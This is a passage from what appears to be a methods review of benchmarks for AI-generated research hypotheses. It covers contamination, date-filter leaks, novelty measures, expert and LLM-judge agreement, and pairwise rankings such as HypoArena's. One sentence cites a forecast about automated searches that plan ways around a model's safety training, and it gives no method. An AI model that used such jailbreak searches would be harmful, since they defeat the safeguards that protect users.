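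The threshold of 0.96 is another weak point because the embedding model gave nearly all AI texts a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98. Raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.965 increased the ratio between the two systems' scores from 1.1 to 3.8. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the systems well, and didn't have people check whether the matched papers contained the ideas. The system that read papers scored higher across the whole range, so the finding that it did better is more reliable than the size of its lead.

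### What HindSight rewards

The most serious flaw in HindSight's design is that Llama-3.3-70B's training data run to December 2023, six months past the June 2023 cutoff. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require training to end before the cutoff. The model may have read any paper that appeared in the second half of 2023, and of the papers published after the cutoff, these have had the longest time to collect citations.

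The leak may affect Jiang's main example of a success, an idea for controlling image generators that matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter appeared in August 2023, so the idea may have come from the model's training data. Both systems ran the same model, so the leak doesn't necessarily explain the difference between them, though a prompt with a specific starting paper could draw out more memorized material than one that only names a topic. Rescoring the ideas against papers from 2024 onward would be an easy check.

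Ideas that nobody pursued score zero, whatever their quality. An idea can fail to match a published paper because it is bad, because it is ahead of its time, because it needs equipment that nobody has, or because the matching paper is missing from the collection. Jiang acknowledges this problem and a bias toward conformity, and considers the bias an acceptable tradeoff for measuring whether ideas anticipate real trends.

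That defense is reasonable if the goal is to predict trends, but predicting what researchers will do is different from judging what they should do. Citations and conference places partly reflect fashion, and Jiang's ten topics make this worse because they were chosen to have at least 100 papers each after the cutoff. In a crowded area, a routine idea has many chances to resemble a successful paper, but it may be worth little to a scientist because someone else would have published it anyway. Swanson's hypothesis was valuable largely because nobody else was about to propose it.

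Vague ideas can also have an advantage. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* with a benchmark called IdeaForecastBench. A model reads the recent literature on one of 52 machine-learning topics and proposes five ideas, and an LLM judge looks for matches among papers from roughly the next three months. The judge scores the problem, the method and the specific contribution from 0 to 3 each. A paper counts as a match if the problem and method scores total at least 5 and the contribution score is at least 2.

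The rule can be strict. One forecast predicted an automated search that would plan its tactics for getting around a model's safety training. The judge accepted a paper whose system chose from a set of seven known attacks, but rejected another on the same problem because its system invented its own strategies.

Even so, the weaker model scored higher when both worked from a summary of the literature. Qwen2.5-14B had at least one match in 95.4% of cases and the stronger GPT-4.1 in 75.6%. Another LLM, which saw no later papers, rated how general the ideas were on a scale from 0 to 12. Qwen's averaged 6.5 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.6. Across all rated ideas, the most general matched a later paper 40.6% of the time and the most specific 20.5%. Li and colleagues do not claim that generality explains Qwen's whole lead, because the two models' ideas overlapped too little in generality for a fair comparison.

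People also disagree about what counts as a match. In an earlier study by the same group, raters decided whether papers fulfilled forecasts. On the 30 pairs that at least two people rated, agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.135). The raters' instructions were brief, and better ones might help. But until people can agree on matches, it is hard to say how accurate an automatic method is.

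### Why date rules expire

HindSight's overlapping dates are an example of contamination, which occurs when a model was trained on a test's answers or can look them up. Benchmarks usually guard against this by using only recent papers, but a fixed cutoff like ResearchBench's, which admits papers from 2024 onward, stops working once developers train new models on those papers.

Some models in ResearchBench's first round of tests had training data from 2024, up to April for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June for Gemini 2.0 Flash and July for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with papers published after July 2024. GPT-4o's retrieval score changed from 45.7% to 45.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 41.5% to 42.4%, so there is little sign that contamination affected the original results. Newer models have since been trained on data from after July 2024. A journal article from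 2024 may also have been online as a preprint in 2023.

Contamination is difficult to detect after the fact. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for a period that its training data may have covered with its forecasts for a later one. The model had a match in 74.4% of cases in the earlier period and 72.8% in the later one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was -5.3 to +8.5 points, which is compatible with no contamination or with a moderate amount. The periods also contained different numbers of papers, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret.

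### Leaks through web search

An agent that can search the web can look up the answer even if it doesn't remember it. Many evaluators try to prevent this by restricting searches to pages from before the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

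El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for later information to get through:

| Kind of leak | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone updates an old page | A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches through 2023 |
| A sidebar shows new content | A 2016 article carried a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023 |
| A page gives the wrong date | A page "last updated" in 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023 |
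| Something is missing | A timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024 |

To measure the effect, they had an LLM forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions and calculated its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and about 0.11 with pages that contained strong leaks. Google had returned a page with the answer for all 93 questions, so the average effect would be smaller over a set that included questions without such a page.

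The questions were about world events, but scientific sources have the same weaknesses. Authors revise preprints, and databases add new findings to old entries. IdeaForecastBench dates each paper by its first version, but Li and colleagues warn that someone would still have to check whether the text is from that date.

A more reliable defense is to cut off the web and let models use only a fixed collection of documents. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test where models predict which papers will gain citations or win awards. Both this approach and the date-limited paper search in AstaBench stop leaks through search, but neither can remove what a model learned in training.

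### Altered laws and registered forecasts

One way to keep a model from relying on its memory of a published answer is to change the answer. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with a published equation and add terms that are scientifically plausible but appear in no published version. For example, they might add a term to a law about earthquake shaking so that the shaking weakens more with distance. They fit the altered law to real data and build a simulator from it. The model then chooses which measurements to take and tries to work out the altered equation.

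The first test measured how much the models remembered by giving them only the variable names and asking for the published formula. Of 118 problems, all fourteen models recalled the formula for 11, and no model recalled it for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, at 44.1%.

Remembering a formula helped the models recover the old part of the law but not the new part. On average, they recovered the published form 92% of the time for formulas that every model remembered and 61% of the time for formulas that none remembered. In both groups, they recovered the complete altered law in only 12% to 13% of cases. GPT-6 did best, at 42%. On the Beer-Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all fourteen models found the textbook form and none found the full altered version.

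These results suggest that testing models on rediscovering familiar laws would greatly overstate their ability to find new ones. Memorization can still raise the benchmark's average score, because a model gets half marks for the published form alone. The share of complete laws recovered is therefore the safer measure.

Tests based on altered laws can show that a model infers a rule from data, as HypoBench's inverted admission rules do, but they can't show that it has discovered something about the world, because the laws are false. They also require a law that someone can write as an equation and simulate. It is hard to see how anyone would construct a realistic alternative to the claim that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's disease, with a consistent set of papers to support it.

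The remedy that works for real hypotheses is to register them before the answers exist. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a dated record of the model, its instructions, the papers it read and its ideas, then scoring the ideas later under a rule fixed in advance. They have not yet done this. ForecastBench and FutureX already collect forecasts in advance for general questions, as CASP does for protein structures.

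Registration rules out contamination because the papers used for scoring don't exist yet when the hypotheses are registered. It doesn't solve the other problems with matching, and it adds a delay. With a window of 30 months, like HindSight's, the tested model would be out of date by the time it was scored. With a window of about three months, like IdeaForecastBench's, most of the matching papers would come from projects already under way, so the test would mainly reward guessing what people are working on. Hypotheses that nobody else is pursuing would still score zero unless someone tested them in a laboratory.

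## Novelty

Scoring hypotheses against later papers favors those that resemble what researchers went on to publish. Many evaluators also want a hypothesis to be unlike any earlier work. They call this novelty, but use the word for at least four different things.

### Four senses of novelty

A hypothesis may be called novel because it is unlike existing text, absent from the scientific literature, unknown to the person rating it, or not obvious to an expert. Hypotheses often meet some of these criteria but not others. A student may never have heard that molecules can block a catalyst's active sites, although chemists know it well. A claim that catalysts slow faster on Tuesdays is probably absent from the literature, but only because nobody has had a reason to make it.

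| Sense | Usual measure | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike existing text | Overlap of word sequences | A known claim in new words |
| Unlike existing text | Embedding distance | A reversal of a known claim, which mentions the same things |
| Unlike existing text | Model surprise | Nonsense, which is hard to predict |
| Absent from the literature | A search by a person or an LLM | An idea that laboratories tested and dropped without publishing |
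| Unknown to the rater | A rating | A published idea that the rater has not read |
| Not obvious to an expert | An expert's comparison, or an LLM judge in the expert's place | A routine question phrased as a gap in the literature |

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested seven automatic measures. Most of them compare a hypothesis with the background text that the LLM received. The simplest counts shared word sequences:

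$$\text{Novelty}_n = 1 - \frac{|N_n(g) \cap N_n(c)|}{|N_n(g) \cup N_n(c)|}$$

$N_n(g)$ and $N_n(c)$ are the sets of $n$-word sequences in the hypothesis and the background. Suppose the background is "molecules block the active sites" and $n$ is 2. The hypothesis "by-products cover the surface" means nearly the same thing but scores 1, the maximum, because it shares no word pairs with the background. "Molecules do not block the active sites" contradicts the background but scores only 0.57, because three of the seven different word pairs in the two sentences are shared.

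Embedding distance handles the paraphrase better because it depends less on exact wording. But it doesn't separate the things a hypothesis mentions from the relation it claims between them, so the contradiction may still get a low novelty score.

Model surprise, or perplexity, measures how hard it is for an LLM to predict the hypothesis from the background:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

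In this formula, $n$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability that the LLM gives word $i$ after reading the background and the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Bao and colleagues calculated perplexity with four LLMs, whose results correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94, but the average had little or no correlation with scientists' novelty ratings. The measure is therefore reliable but does not measure what the scientists meant by novelty.

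A literature search comes closer to testing whether a hypothesis is new in the sense most people mean, but its results depend on the search terms. Chemists call the blocking of a catalyst's active sites "poisoning", so a search for "blocked sites" could miss relevant papers. A search also can't find failed experiments that nobody wrote up, so an idea that specialists abandoned years ago may look new to an LLM.

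### AI ideas that reviewers rated as more novel

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language processing researchers to write one research idea each within ten days. The ideas were proposals for new ways of prompting LLMs, not hypotheses in the strict sense. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it looked up papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. An LLM then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written them.

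The reviewers gave the human ideas an average novelty score of 4.84 out of 10 and the AI ideas 5.64, a statistically significant difference. AI ideas hand-picked by one of the study's researchers scored 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison was uneven because the agent submitted the best of about 200 candidates, while 37 of the 49 human writers thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers placed their submission in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is about typical for them. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether both put the same ideas near the top or the bottom, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

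The reviewers also used different senses of novelty. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers to show that an idea wasn't new. Others relied on memory, and one called an idea reasonably novel if there was no earlier work, "which I'm not aware of".

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper, and new reviewers scored the results.

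| | Novelty of human ideas | Novelty of AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| As proposals | 4.91 | 5.78 |
| After someone carried them out | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The AI ideas lost their lead, and the small remaining difference was not significant. Vagueness, a common complaint about the AI proposals in the first study, is a likelier explanation than harsher reviewers or changes to the ideas. A reviewer can imagine something original in a vague proposal, but a finished paper has to say exactly what the method does. Harsher reviewers can't explain the lost lead, because they would have marked down the human ideas too. Changes to the ideas don't seem to explain it either. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the core method, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that Si and colleagues attributed only a small part of the overall gap to such changes.

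### The survey of preprint authors

The survey by Bao and colleagues is much larger and concerns hypotheses in the natural and social sciences. It began with 121,640 preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal publication. Of these, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. The survey had four steps:

1. An LLM extracted each paper's hypotheses, the puzzle it addressed and the background facts.
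2. A program discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence too similar to the authors' own hypotheses.
3. Each of 26 LLMs read the puzzle and the background and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.
4. An author of the paper received five clearly different AI hypotheses and rated them.

Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (about 6%) took part. After exclusions for carelessness and other problems, 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They were similar to non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and previous work involving AI, but scientists with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

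Each set contained three ratings from 1 to 9 and a fourth rating, from 1 to 7, of how willing the author was to pursue the hypothesis in a new paper.

| Quality | Rating of 1 | Rating of 5 | Rating of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Rephrases the background | Adds ideas that the background would lead one to expect | Follows an unconventional path and would matter if true |
| Probability | Incoherent and very likely false | As likely to be true as false | Very likely true, even without a test |
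| Feasibility | Nobody could measure the variables | A rough plan for a test is possible | An experiment comes readily to mind |

The novelty scale combines several of the senses above. The lowest rating is based on resemblance to a text, the middle on obviousness, and the highest also on importance. None of the three descriptions covers whether the idea is already in the literature. The definitions also built in some trade-off between novelty and probability, because under the instructions a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", while the top novelty rating went to unconventional reasoning.

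### How well automatic measures matched the authors

Bao and colleagues built a test from 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same author had rated one as more novel than the other. A measure was correct if it gave the more novel hypothesis the higher score. Word overlap, embedding distance, perplexity and the other existing measures did about as well as guessing. So did three leading reward models, which are trained to score text as people would and were right 47% to 51% of the time.

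LLM judges that rated each hypothesis on the authors' scales picked the more novel one in a pair only 30% to 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, apparently because they often gave both hypotheses nearly the same rating. When Bao and colleagues asked them to compare the two directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices shifted with the order of the pair and the wording of the question. Across novelty, feasibility and probability, no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings, including those of the best judge, which could search the web. All three judges that Bao and colleagues tried put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors often gave very low scores. Telling the judges to use extreme scores where appropriate raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

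Some of these measures may still succeed at their own tasks. An LLM that searches the literature may be right that an idea is unpublished, even if an author who worked on the problem for years finds it predictable. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. But a benchmark can't use any of these scores as a substitute for an expert's rating.

A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the authors' preferences did better, choosing the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. But it had an advantage over the text measures because it also received the author's own hypotheses. Authors tended to find ideas close to their own less novel, so the model could have learned to look for that similarity.

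The judges also preferred AI hypotheses to human ones. In a separate test, two of them rated the authors' hypotheses and the AI hypotheses from the same background:

| Judge | Novelty of authors' hypotheses | Novelty of AI hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.20 | 7.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.36 | 6.67 |

The survey can't show whether this preference was wrong, since the authors rated only AI hypotheses. The human reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study leaned the same way. But the two judges differed by more than a point on the size of the gap, and in Jiang's HindSight test, an LLM judge's novelty ratings went down as the test's scores for later impact went up. Both findings make the judges' ratings a poor basis for claiming that AI hypotheses are more original.

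### Hypotheses that predict no effect

A claim that something has no effect is interesting when people expect an effect. Its novelty is hard to measure from text, because it mentions the same things as the claim it contradicts.

Bao and colleagues counted what they call substantive null hypotheses, in which researchers expect to find no effect. They left out the routine "no difference" statements that researchers set up to reject. In one example, researchers proposed that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change hostility between supporters of the two main US parties, because this hostility rests on stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was instead that more content from the other side would reduce hostility, and o3's was that the effect would depend on how partisan people were.

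Humans proposed such a null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all of the LLMs did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers where humans had proposed one, none of the 26 LLMs did. Longer background text and web search didn't close the gap. The gap also appeared in a sample of 2026 journal articles that had no preprint, where the rates were 1.0% for humans and at most 0.35% for the LLMs.

The difference between humans and LLMs is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. In testing, the program that identified null hypotheses made about five mistakes per thousand sentences. It measured rates of about eight per thousand for humans and under four for LLMs, so errors could make up a large part of both counts. The human hypotheses also came from finished papers, and some authors may have written theirs after finding no effect, whereas the LLMs had no results to guide them.

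Because null hypotheses are rare, a system that never proposed one would lose almost no points on a typical benchmark. To test whether a system can propose them, a benchmark would need tasks in which "no effect" is the right answer.

### What authors wanted to pursue

Bao and colleagues also estimated how authors' ratings of a hypothesis related to their willingness to pursue it. With the other ratings held equal, willingness rose by 0.31 points for each extra point of probability, 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists favor probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones. The weights support this, though authors still preferred the more novel of two otherwise equal hypotheses.

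A 0.1 increase in a hypothesis's embedding similarity to the author's own hypotheses (maximum 1) was associated with a probability rating about 0.34 points higher and a novelty rating about 0.32 points lower. After accounting for the ratings, willingness was also 0.13 points higher.

Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses than less cited scientists in the same field, even when their ratings were equal. They did not rate the hypotheses as significantly less novel, feasible or probable. Willingness was lowest in social science and highest in medicine, but this difference was mainly among senior researchers.

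Asking authors about their own papers is useful because they know the problem in detail, including unpublished experiments, and have a reason to take the task seriously. A panel of outsiders might mistake a standard idea for a new one or miss a practical obstacle. Almost all the authors also confirmed that the extracted puzzle and background represented their paper.

However, authors are not neutral judges of ideas close to their own work. A chemist who has published evidence that molecules block a catalyst's active sites will probably find "By-products cover the surface" likely and unoriginal, though a chemist from another field might find it new. The first chemist may give a rival explanation, such as fused particles, a low probability because their experiments ruled it out or because it threatens their paper. The rating alone doesn't show which reason applied. The preference for similar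 ideas isn't proof of bias either, since the authors had evidence for their own hypotheses and similar ones may be more likely to be true.

The raters also knew that an AI had written everything they rated. This could have lowered all the ratings, especially those for willingness, but it doesn't undermine comparisons between the hypotheses. Most of the 26 LLMs date from 2024 and 2025, so the ratings reflect weaker systems than the best available now.

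### Whether an expert would find it obvious

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied the sense of novelty that is hardest to automate. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, covers research questions in computer science, not hypotheses. An LLM reconstructed 1,434 questions from 746 published papers, and other LLMs then read the background papers and wrote five questions of their own for each one. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions on originality, non-obviousness and whether they addressed a gap in earlier work.

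The test format changed the results. Both judges scored GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the researchers' question in 27.2% of cases when they saw each question separately, and in 49.1% when they saw all the questions together. GPT-5.5 had an advantage in both formats because it had five chances to beat one question.

Sinhahajari and colleagues then had two experts compare questions on 50 items without knowing which came from GPT-5.5.

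| Evaluator | Found GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Found the researchers' question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts and the judges clearly leaned in opposite directions, but two experts and 50 items are a small basis for a general conclusion. The second expert preferred the researchers' question 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times, a split that could easily arise by chance. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the items, but given how often each favored the researchers, they would have agreed on about 49% if they had chosen independently.

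The experts complained that many AI questions were narrow, like small changes to a background paper. Embedding similarity did not detect this, since the researchers' questions were closer to the background papers. When asked directly which question was less tied to its sources, the judges chose the researchers' question 82% and 90% of the time. These choices matched the first expert's views on non-obviousness in 72% to 76% of cases, which Sinhahajari and colleagues take as evidence that narrowness shapes expert judgment. Most of that agreement would occur anyway, because the judges and the first expert both nearly always chose the researchers' questions. The judges' choices matched the second expert's views in only 46% to 50% of cases.

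Another test also suggests that narrowness is not the whole explanation. When a revised prompt led Gemini 3.1 Pro to write much broader questions, the experts still preferred the researchers' questions in 62% and 56% of 50 new comparisons.

These experts judged human work more novel, while the reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study judged AI work more novel. Much of the difference may come from the human work used for comparison. RQ-Bench drew its questions from published papers in the top 10% of their subfield by citations, while most of the people in the earlier study had to invent an idea within ten days. Whether an AI system looks more novel than humans can therefore depend on which human work it is compared with.

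### Whether novelty belongs in a score

HypoBench (Liu et al.) puts explanatory power ahead of novelty because a familiar explanation is still useful if it is correct. Evidence on novelty ratings supports this choice. Reviewers agree only slightly more than they would by chance, automatic measures do not match authors' ratings, and AI ideas were rated less novel after people had carried them out.

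There is still a good case for measuring novelty. A benchmark that rewards only probable explanations would give high marks to a system that repeats textbooks. Scientists already lean toward probable and familiar ideas when they choose what to pursue, and such a benchmark would push AI systems the same way. Reviewers also value novelty. In Si and colleagues' first study, the overall score correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility.

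Adding novelty to other ratings is a poor way to include it, because high novelty can offset low probability. On the scales in the survey of preprint authors, a hypothesis rated 9 for novelty, 1 for probability and 5 for feasibility would total 15, the same as one rated 5 on all three. The first is very likely false, while the second might be worth an experiment.

A better approach would be to judge first whether each hypothesis explains the evidence, and then report novelty separately for those that do. For research meant for publication, the most useful definition of novelty is absence from the literature, because others can check it. The evaluator would name the closest earlier paper and say what the hypothesis adds, as some of Si and colleagues' reviewers did when they linked to existing work. A specialist could then decide whether the addition is obvious. That judgment would still be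 subjective, but readers could see its basis.

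## Overall quality by rating and pairwise comparison

A laboratory that can test only three of fifty hypotheses needs to know which are best overall, and separate measures of coverage or novelty don't show that. Evaluators mainly judge overall quality by rating each hypothesis against a list of criteria or by comparing two and choosing the better one. Benchmarks usually use an LLM as the judge, so their scores are reliable only to the extent that the LLM agrees with experts.

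### Rating with a rubric

HypoArena, the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, uses a rubric, a written list of six criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Systems submit every hypothesis with supporting evidence or a plan for testing it.

| Criterion | What the judge rates | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | Each hypothesis | Does it rest on specific facts of the case? |
| Inferential insight | Each hypothesis | Does it go beyond restating those facts? |
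| Evidential justification | Each hypothesis | Does the evidence support it without overclaiming? |
| Breadth | The whole set | Does the set cover several directions that the facts support? |
| Distinctness | The whole set | Do the hypotheses differ from one another? |
| Utility | The whole set | Would the set help someone plan an investigation? |

The overall score is the average of two parts:

$$S = \frac{Q_{\text{pair}} + Q_{\text{set}}}{2}$$

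Here $Q_{\text{pair}}$ is the average rating on the first three criteria across all the hypotheses, and $Q_{\text{set}}$ is the average rating on the last three. Suppose a system offers two explanations for the slowing catalyst, blocked sites and fused particles. The judge rates the first 5, 3 and 4 (average 4) and the second 4, 2 and 3 (average 3), so $Q_{\text{pair}}$ is 3.5. It rates the set 3, 5 and 4, so $Q_{\text{set}}$ is 4 and the overall score is 3.75.

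Ratings bunch together near the top of the scale. In HypoArena's scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the ratings were 4 or higher. Human ratings also bunch together. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), ten raters with postgraduate degrees scored 40 ideas from four methods, one of which gave an LLM three randomly chosen concepts to combine. Average quality ranged only from 3.68 to 4.03, and the random method scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated system then ran experiments on the same ideas and wrote reports. When an LLM judge compared the reports in pairs, the random method came clearly last. Pairwise comparison may separate good ideas from weak ones better than rating does, or the experiments may have exposed weaknesses that the raters could not see.

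### Turning comparisons into a ranking

A judge that compares two answers doesn't have to commit to a number. The difficulty is turning thousands of wins and losses into a ranking, because a simple win rate favors systems that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model solves this by giving each system a strength $\pi$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

Suppose system A wins 30 of its 40 comparisons with system B. The best estimate is that A is 30/10 = 3 times as strong, so the model gives it a 75% chance of winning the next one. If B is twice as strong as a third system, C, then A is six times as strong as C and should beat it 86% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. The model assumes that strength is a single number, so it would fit badly if A tended to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

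Judges also often find two answers equally good. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson extended the model to include ties:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \theta\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\theta\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \theta\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}$$

The parameter $\theta$ describes how common ties are. Suppose A wins 24 comparisons, B wins 6 and 10 are ties. Then $\pi_A/\pi_B$ = 24/6 = 4 and $\theta$ = 10/√(24 × 6) ≈ 0.83. With these values, the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, B a 15% chance and a tie a 25% chance, matching the observed shares. For two equally strong systems with the same $\theta$, the chance of a tie rises to 29%.

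The earlier benchmark *IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2025) uses rankings differently. LLMs generate ideas from the work cited by each of 2,374 influential papers in eight fields, and an LLM then ranks these ideas together with the source paper's own idea. According to *FlowPIE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test its own method, the score depends on where the paper's idea ranks, with separate rankings for novelty and feasibility. Guo and colleagues found that LLMs did well on novelty but had more trouble with feasibility.

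*LigBench* (2026) combines comparison with rating. An LLM repeatedly compares an idea with similar papers that already have scores, and a program adjusts the idea's score until it settles. Evaluators can interpret the final score, from 0 to 5, without knowing which other systems took part.

### How HypoArena works

HypoArena's 988 source documents include 244 biomedical articles, 218 machine-learning papers and 163 social-science articles. The other 363 are company filings with analysts' reports, accounts of computer failures, and accident investigations, so more than a third of the benchmark is not about science. Each document goes through the following steps:

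1. GPT-5.4 reconstructs the context, the facts of the case without the conclusion, in the way described earlier.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the reference from the finished document. Scientific cases get one hypothesis and the others get several.
3. The LLM that checks the context for leaks also checks that the source document supports the reference and that the context contains enough evidence for it. If a check fails, GPT-5.4 gets comments and tries again.
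4. The competing models read the context and write their own hypotheses.
5. A judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, reads the context and two anonymous answers. It chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which give A 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points.
6. The judge compares the same answers again in the opposite order, and a program averages the two results.
7. Davidson's model turns the results into ratings, starting from 1500.

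Step 6 protects against a judge that favors whichever answer comes first. If such a judge gives A 0.75 when A comes first and 0.25 when A comes second, the average is 0.5, a tie.

The table shows the ratings from the main judge, the ranks from a second judge (MiMo V2 Pro) that repeated all the comparisons, and the main judge's rubric scores for the same answers. The reference competed anonymously alongside the 15 models.

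| Entry | Rating | Rank with second judge | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1654 | 1 | 4.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1653 | 2 | 4.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 3 | 4.73 |
| Reference | 1591 | 7 | 4.85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1583 | 5 | 4.59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1582 | 4 | 4.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1535 | 6 | 4.36 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 1509 | 9 | 4.51 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1499 | 10 | 4.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1485 | 8 | 4.24 |
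| GLM-5 | 1464 | 11 | 4.44 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1424 | 14 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1422 | 12 | 4.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1394 | 13 | 4.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1346 | 15 | 4.13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1290 | 16 | 4.08 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.3 points, which is negligible. On the chess rating scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, that lead gives a 50.2% chance of winning. Developers have since released stronger models.

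The ratings span more than 360 points, while the rubric scores span less than one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison separates models more finely, and calculate that rubrics compress the differences by a factor of 430 to 725. That factor has little meaning because it divides rating points by rubric points, so doubling the rating scale would double it. The narrow range of rubric scores isn't necessarily a problem, since an average over 988 cases can be precise enough to make a gap of 0.1 reliable.

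GPT-5.4 mini and the reference ranked thirteenth and fourth in the pairwise comparisons, but eighth and first by rubric score. At least one method must be misjudging these entries. Experts tested only the comparisons, so it is not known how well the rubric scores would match their views.

### Why the reference came fourth

Three models beat the reference, which is surprising because the reference comes from a document whose author already knew the conclusion. This result does not show that these models propose better hypotheses than scientists do.

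GPT-5.4 wrote the reference, so the ranking doesn't include the scientists' own words. For accident reports, it was instructed to identify the official probable cause and then construct hypotheses from a different angle, so those references differ from the investigators' answer.

The judge also has no information about which hypothesis turned out to be true. It is instructed to treat anything outside the context as speculation. If the scientists' hypothesis depended on an observation that GPT-5.4 left out of the context, the judge would mark it down, even if an experiment had confirmed it.

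The reference's rank is also unstable. It came second in safety investigation and ninth in social science. It fell to seventh overall with the second judge, while no other entry moved more than two places.

Some evidence suggests that the comparisons pick up real quality. The machine-learning papers were conference submissions, and the reference's rating was 47 points higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones. On the chess scale, 47 points would raise an even chance of winning to 57%. But reviewers also accept papers for their experiments and writing, which the judge did not see.

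GPT-5.4, which wrote the contexts, also competed and came third. It may have found its own contexts easier to interpret, and when the reference lost to GPT-5.4, it in a sense lost to the same model working without the answer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model to build the cases could introduce bias. Rebuilding some cases with a different model and checking whether GPT-5.4 still came third would show how large the effect is.

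### Agreement with experts on the ranking

To test the judge, Zhong and colleagues had experts and the judge separately evaluate 1,500 pairs of answers in biomedicine, finance and social science. They then compared the two rankings of 16 models using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Sixteen models make 120 pairs. The overall tau was 0.90, or 114 pairs in the same order and 6 in opposite orders. It was 0.97 in finance and 0.85 in social science, but only 0.53 in biomedicine, or about 92 pairs in the same order and 28 in opposite orders.

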